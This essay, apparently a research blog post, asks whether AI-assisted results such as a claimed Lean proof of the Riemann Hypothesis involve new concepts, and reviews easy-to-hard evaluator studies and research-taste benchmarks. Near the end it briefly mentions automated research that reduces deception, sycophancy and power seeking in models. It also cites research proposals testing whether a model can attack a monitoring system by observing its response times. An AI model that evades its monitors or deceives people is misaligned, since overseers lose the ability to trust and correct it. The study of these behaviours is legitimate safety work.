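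Any new concept is therefore likely to be in the proof of the estimate. Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a similar question about curves over finite number systems. Stepanov's method finds a polynomial that is zero at every point we want to count. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, so there are at most d points. If the polynomial is zero m times over at each point, as (x − 3)² is zero twice over at x = 3, the limit falls to d/m.

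You can find a polynomial's repeated zeros from its derivatives, but whole numbers don't have derivatives in the ordinary sense. The new proof gets a similar effect from a chain of theta lifts, which are an established way to turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift imitates one more repetition of a zero. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand when X is a million.

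This is probably the best candidate so far for a new concept in the proof, since it gives whole numbers something like a property of polynomials. But it could equally be a new use of a familiar tool, and even Alpöge says he hasn't mastered the mathematics around it.

Early impressions suggest that the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis recombines existing mathematics on a huge scale. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of links between number theory and symmetrical functions. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

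Zador tried to measure this breadth by sorting the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29% of the links between its steps joined two different fields. He writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. His figures are rough, because he isn't a mathematician and a program assigned the fields from file names and the names of results. Another map of the same code, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also assigns fields automatically, and its labels match a language model's classification only about half the time.

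### The length of the proof

The length of a 17-million-line proof does not show that it contains new ideas, or that it lacks the right ones. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools it needs, many of which are established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean.

Volunteers who tried to delete unused code could remove only about 8% of it. But within five days Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the whole proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Better definitions can greatly shorten a proof, but so can removing repetition, and the line counts don't show which did more.

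Alpöge first estimated that an English version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but the estimate later fell to about 60,000. Jay uses the first figure to estimate that the short version would take up fewer than 1,300 pages. The same calculation with the corrected figure gives about 310 pages, though each line of short code may contain more.

On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. The manuscript doesn't prove the Riemann hypothesis, so it doesn't support the comparison it invited between a person who had found the right ideas and a machine that had used brute force. Torres reports that within about eight hours several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself says it is far from ready.

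About ninety people and their coding agents did the most thorough check by translating the manuscript into Lean. According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), they found 293 statements that are false as printed. Many of these could be slips that are easy to repair. The serious problem is that the whole argument rests on one step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so proving that step would prove the hypothesis.

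The table shows how the main texts compared at the end of November 2026.

| Text | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's proof, written with Claude | About 17 million lines of Lean | Several independent programs have accepted it |
| The rewrite by Sernau and colleagues | About 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in a more readable edition | Several independent programs have accepted the short edition |
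| Michael Rubinstein's guide, written with three AI systems | 265 pages | Relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove |
| Jimmie Adriazola's account, drafted with Claude | 73 pages | Lists the steps that it takes on trust |
| Masullo's manuscript | 940 pages | Relies on a step equivalent to the hypothesis |

### Counterexamples and definitions

Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, gave a more detailed version of the sceptical view in an August post, which The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* summarises. He was very impressed by AI's results, one of which settled a problem in Ramsey theory that he hadn't necessarily expected anyone to solve in his lifetime. But he noticed that the most celebrated results were nearly all counterexamples. Models could also prove difficult general statements, though none as strong as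 the strongest they had disproved.

He thinks that finding examples suits machines because many search methods benefit from broad knowledge and huge numbers of attempts. A model can try every standard example, build an object one step at a time or pick one at random. Other methods require what he calls a "nose", the sense of whether an approach is making progress. GPT-5.6 Pro often reported reducing his question to a narrower one, and it could do this five times without obvious progress. He suspects that published proofs don't teach this skill because they leave out the failed approaches.

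The results of October and November have made part of this out of date. Blowup is still a kind of counterexample, since one badly behaved flow is enough to prove it. But the Riemann hypothesis is a statement about infinitely many zeros, and no single example could prove it. It is much less clear whether Claude had good instincts about which approach would work, because Alpöge guided the work with Claude over several months. He says that he chose the approach and that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

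Gowers also proposed a test for future AI, which is to find a proof as surprising as the one that solved the cap-set problem in 2016. That proof used a method unlike anything he had thought of trying. The problem can be described with the card game Set, which has 81 cards with four features, each with three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if, on every feature, they are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no "set". With n features there are 3ⁿ cards. The old limits allowed a cap set to contain roughly one card in every n, but the 2016 proof showed that it must have fewer than about 2.756ⁿ cards when n is large. With 1,000 features, this lowers the limit from about one card in a thousand to less than one in 10³⁶.

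Whether the Riemann proof passes this test depends on how surprising its method looks once people understand it. People may then argue about whether the method was already in the training data, as The Next Web predicted in August.

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, thinks theorems are the wrong place to look for new concepts. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he describes one of his best results, which took only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries were in place. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding a framework in which it was easy to state. He thinks the real innovation in the paper where he proved it was a pair of definitions, one of which he later used to solve a well-known problem.

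Bessis argues that solving a big conjecture used to prove that someone had made a conceptual advance. He thinks that, because of AI, this is no longer true. He cites Daniel Litt's account of First Proof, a set of ten research questions that mathematicians released in February 2026. Litt estimated that AI systems had solved six to eight of them, but wrote that people often developed useful new objects and terminology while writing their solutions, which the models usually didn't do.

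If Bessis is right, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is only weak evidence of a new concept, however famous the problem was. The proof could even make new concepts less likely. Bessis quotes Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, as saying that nobody can find the right definitions by pure thought and that mathematicians need problems whose solution requires a new key concept. An AI that solves such a problem without a new concept removes a reason to look for one. A few days before the September results, Tao (2026) similarly warned that an AI solution to Navier–Stokes might spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

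### Two replies

The sceptics can't rule out that the Riemann proof contains new ideas until people have read it. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". That objection doesn't apply to the quasi-Riemann proof, which experts have read.

A proof can also contain a concept that its authors never named. Soon after the cap-set proof appeared, Tao rewrote it in a more symmetrical form. His version is based on what is now called slice rank, a measure of how complicated a function of several variables is. Other mathematicians then used slice rank on different problems, such as limiting how large a family of sets can be if it avoids a pattern called a sunflower. The original proof didn't define slice rank, so even a full list of its definitions would not have included the concept.

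Another reply is that there were no new concepts because none were necessary. Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching further than any person could. Every theorem already follows from the axioms, so a proof is a path that a wide enough search can find. This explains well how a problem can be hard for people without needing a new concept. Each person knows only a few fields well, so no one person may be able to find a proof that draws on a dozen.

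Some problems may still need a new concept. The problems AI has solved are a biased sample, because any that need a concept it can't form would still be unsolved. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, since its questions are already stated precisely and a computer can check the answers. The 1900 question about simultaneity had neither advantage.

De Toffoli and Duede, by contrast, argue that a proof has to give people understanding, and that the AI proofs haven't done so. By their definition the Riemann hypothesis is still unproved, but this is mainly a disagreement about the word "proof", since the code settles whether the hypothesis is true. Alpöge's own view of the proof is surprisingly close to theirs. McBurnett reports him as saying that mathematicians still lack the right concepts and that any real difficulty is a sign of a bad setup.

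### What would decide it

The formal code records every definition the proof uses, so the question is easier to investigate here than it is for Einstein or Black. But the code can't settle the question if a new concept has to be one that nobody could construct from older ones. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so any concept in the code is built from what Lean's logic already provided. No proof of this kind can contain a new concept in that strict sense.

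A more useful test is to look for definitions that the proofs rely on heavily and that mathematicians didn't already have. A definition's absence from Mathlib is a poor sign of novelty because the library lacks so much established mathematics, so researchers would have to compare the code with the published literature. Rubinstein has started by listing the published results that the code uses. His guide also reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms. This suggests that people can state the main steps without new vocabulary, although they might still need some to prove them.

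How often a definition appears in the code isn't enough evidence either, because naming a dull expression also makes a repetitive proof much shorter. Slice rank was valuable because it helped with problems unrelated to cards. The strongest evidence would be a definition that people extract from the Riemann proof, explain to one another and use to solve a problem in another area.

McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to a further version of the hypothesis, for families of number systems, assuming three published theorems. This shows that the method isn't limited to one problem. But the new problem was closely related to the original, and Alpöge had already expected the method to work on it, so the extension is weak evidence about whether the proof contains a concept of wider use.

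The search for better versions of the proofs could produce stronger evidence on whether new concepts were needed. Tao distinguishes the first proof of a result from its right proof, and regards finding the right one as the most valuable part of the process. This work has begun. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. If a new definition emerges, it may be hard to tell whether Claude had the concept or people formed it while trying to understand Claude's work.

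A proof's Lean code may not record the ideas that led to it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who showed that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one, so a definition in one version might have no counterpart in the other. Records of the conversations between Alpöge and Claude might show when an idea first appeared and who suggested it.

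Even if everyone adopts a new definition, that doesn't show that the proof needed it, since somebody might later find a proof that doesn't use it. It is easier to show that a question didn't need a new concept, because a single proof in the old vocabulary is enough, provided that it is short enough for someone to find. Mathematicians already have such a proof for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

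## What follows for training on easy problems with reliable labels?

A computer can check a formal proof whatever concepts it uses. In most other research, somebody has to judge the answer, and a missing concept can keep the judge from recognising a correct answer as well as keep the solver from finding one. Suppose an evaluator learns to mark physics homework from easy examples with reliable labels, such as a passenger who walks forwards at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, and so moves at 31 relative to the ground. The exact figure is lower by about a hundred-trillionth of a metre per second, too little for anybody to fault the label. If the evaluator learns from such examples that speeds add, it will mark a correct solution in special relativity as an addition mistake when the solution combines two speeds of half the speed of light into four-fifths of it.

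So anyone who wants to train a model on easy problems and use it on hard ones should ask how far both the solver and the judge generalize.

### Marking harder problems

In 2024 Zhiqing Sun and colleagues tried this with competition mathematics in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. Their problems came from MATH, a collection that sorts problems into five levels of difficulty. The researchers had solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3 but used only the questions from levels 4 and 5. They hoped that recognising a good solution is easier than writing one, so that a judge would generalize further than a solver. The method had three steps:

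1. Train a language model on the easy solutions, so that it can write attempts of its own.
2. Train an evaluator, also on easy problems only, to predict whether each step of a solution is correct. Some versions also predict whether the final answer is right.
3. Have the first model write many attempts at a hard problem, add up the evaluator's scores for each answer, and choose the answer with the highest total.

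Suppose three attempts give the answer 12, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two give 15, with scores of 0.8 and 0.9. The answer 12 wins a simple majority vote, but 15 wins by 1.7 to 0.6 when the votes are weighted by score.

With the evaluator and 1,024 attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of a 500-problem test. Majority voting among 256 attempts had reached 46% at best. The evaluator's advantage over majority voting was larger on the harder problems, which is good evidence that its judgement carried over to them. In programming, using an evaluator trained on introductory problems to choose the best of 16 attempts solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 6% for a single attempt without it.

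The researchers also used the evaluator's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 34% on the same test, slightly above the previous best of 33%, which had used training problems from all five levels. But most of the improvement over the same model before reinforcement learning was on easy problems. Accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on levels 1 to 3 and only from 14.9% to 16% on levels 4 and 5, which is about three more hard problems out of roughly 260.

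Models now solve nearly all problems of this kind, so the scores are of historical interest. Much of the later progress came from rewarding models for final answers that a program could check. This method requires an answer key at every level of difficulty. Researchers also continued to work on using fewer labels. *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, for example, reports modest gains from labelling a small share of easy problems.

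The evaluator could generalize because the rules of algebra are the same at every level. Going from x² = 5x to x = 5 loses the solution x = 0, whether the problem is level 1 or level 5. A harder problem usually needs more steps, or a less obvious choice of steps, but the evaluator can still judge them one at a time. The models had also been trained on a large body of mathematical text, which probably covered the concepts in the hard problems. Hase and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for their own results.

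### Concepts that pay off later

A new concept can change what counts as a good answer. Cao and Yang distinguish the resulting verifier gap from a delay in getting results. A trial of a new drug may take years, but everybody knows from the start what success would look like. With a new concept, people may be unable to state the tasks that would show its worth, because stating them requires the concept itself.

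Galois's groups are an example. One of the largest projects in twentieth-century mathematics was to list all the finite simple groups, the building blocks of every other finite group. Nobody could have counted this in Galois's favour in 1831, because nobody could have asked for such a list. His referees at the French Academy, Siméon Denis Poisson and Sylvestre Lacroix, found his argument too unclear to judge. They also objected that his condition for solving an equation referred to its solutions, because they held him to the existing standard, which called for a test that one could apply to the coefficients.

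Cao and Yang suggest that AI systems may need something like curiosity-driven research, in which many explorers keep apparently useless concepts until a use turns up. This would probably save some good ideas, but it would also save many bad ones, and every extra concept enlarges the space of possible solutions to search.

The gap may matter less than it appears, though. Cao and Yang argue that an evaluator can't estimate a concept's full value in advance, but a judge who only has to decide whether to keep the concept doesn't need to know that. Black's heat capacities predicted the temperatures of mixtures straight away. Galois's criterion could settle whether a particular equation had a solution in radicals, a question mathematicians already understood. The concepts most at risk are those with no early use of this kind.

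### Proofs and proposals

Machine-checked proof mostly avoids the problem. The checker confirms that each definition is well formed and that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, which doesn't require understanding what the definitions are for. This is why the Lean and Mathlib communities could certify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, before mathematicians understood it. People only had to check that the formal statement matched the original question, which used established vocabulary.

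Training with a proof checker doesn't require a judge that generalizes from easy problems to hard ones, since the labels are equally reliable at every level of difficulty. The learner still has to find some proofs, because it learns little if the checker rejects every attempt.

A research proposal has no such checker. *TASTE*, a benchmark that Baig, Joren and Benton released in August 2026, tests whether models can at least predict which proposals experienced AI safety researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers took part, with four scoring the proposals for each question from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

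To estimate how well a human expert would do, Baig and colleagues compared these preferences with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person. The scores matched the preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from chance. The uncertainty is larger still because the pairs overlap, using only 50 different proposals. Sarah Wang reran the benchmark on three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Astra scored below chance, and the other two scored near chance.

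Some of the models' mistakes were unrelated to the difficulty of the ideas. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

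The human labels also have problems. Before discussion, researchers comparing proposals for the same question agreed only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised this to 68%. The filter is sensible for building a benchmark, but it may remove the proposals that matter here, because researchers are likely to be unsure or divided about an unfamiliar concept.

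Two other projects from late 2026 compared models with human researchers. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities' broad directions but were far behind on specific approaches. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can anticipate a field, but it would be a poor test of conceptual novelty, because a proposal based on a concept that nobody published in 2026 would score badly regardless of its quality.

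### Research with a score

Models do much better on problems that experiments can settle. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models directed experiments on eight AI research problems while a separate agent wrote the code. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the compute counts as twice as good. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as good as the human baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). *TasteVal* fixed the research problems in advance, so this result doesn't conflict with the low scores on *TASTE*.

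Safety research has similar successes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor, looked at the score and tried again. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

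(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model is honest in 60% of cases and training raises this to 80%, the method has closed half the gap to full honesty. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across several benchmarks, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. This made it hard to succeed by exploiting the quirks of one benchmark.

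For all ten failures, the agents' best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven failures for which 28 experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the best agent method beat the best human one. This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts.

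Chen and colleagues also ran two agents that could only pursue methods a language model rated as sufficiently novel. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. But a method can differ from earlier methods without using a new concept, and the failures were already known. Sycophancy, for example, had a name, a definition (giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth) and several benchmarks. Someone had to recognise it as a single kind of failure before an agent could reduce it. frmsaul (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving and why.

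None of these experiments isolates conceptual novelty. Nobody sorted the *TASTE* proposals by whether they needed a new concept, and a typical one would test whether a model can attack a monitoring system more effectively after observing details such as its response times. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the human estimate therefore reflects judgments of fairly ordinary research. A better test would use pairs of proposals of similar difficulty and writing quality, where only one introduced a new concept and researchers already knew how both had turned out.

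### More labels, or better tests

One practical conclusion is that people should label conceptually new work themselves rather than rely on a judge trained on easier material. Many related labels already exist. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions, with the reviewers' soundness scores.

In 1831, Poisson and Lacroix rejected Galois's paper, and a learner trained on their label would have learned to reject group theory. Joseph Liouville worked through Galois's papers in the 1840s, judged the result correct and published it. All three were distinguished mathematicians, but Liouville had put in the work needed to follow the new ideas. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong, an online forum, calculated that its researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Expert labels on new concepts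 are probably worth having only if the experts get far more time than that, which will leave few labels to train on.

Alternatively, people can judge a new idea by consequences they can check without understanding the idea. An astronomer can measure how far a star's image shifts near the Sun without knowing anything about curved spacetime. British expeditions made this measurement during the eclipse of 1919, and their results supported general relativity's prediction of about 1.7 arcseconds.

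But Einstein could easily have failed the same test a few years earlier, when he still predicted a shift of 0.83 arcseconds. Astronomers travelled to Russia to measure the shift during the eclipse of August 1914, but the war stopped the German expedition and clouds blocked the view of an American one. Accurate measurements would have shown about twice the predicted shift. A judge who discarded ideas after one wrong prediction would then have discarded the equivalence principle, although the mistake was elsewhere in the calculation. Checking consequences works better if the judge keeps a promising concept long enough for somebody to correct the theory around it.

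It also requires a consequence that someone can check in time. An AI safety researcher can measure whether a method reduces deception in today's models. As frmsaul notes, it is harder to score whether the method will still work on a much more capable model. No one can measure that directly until the more capable model already exists.
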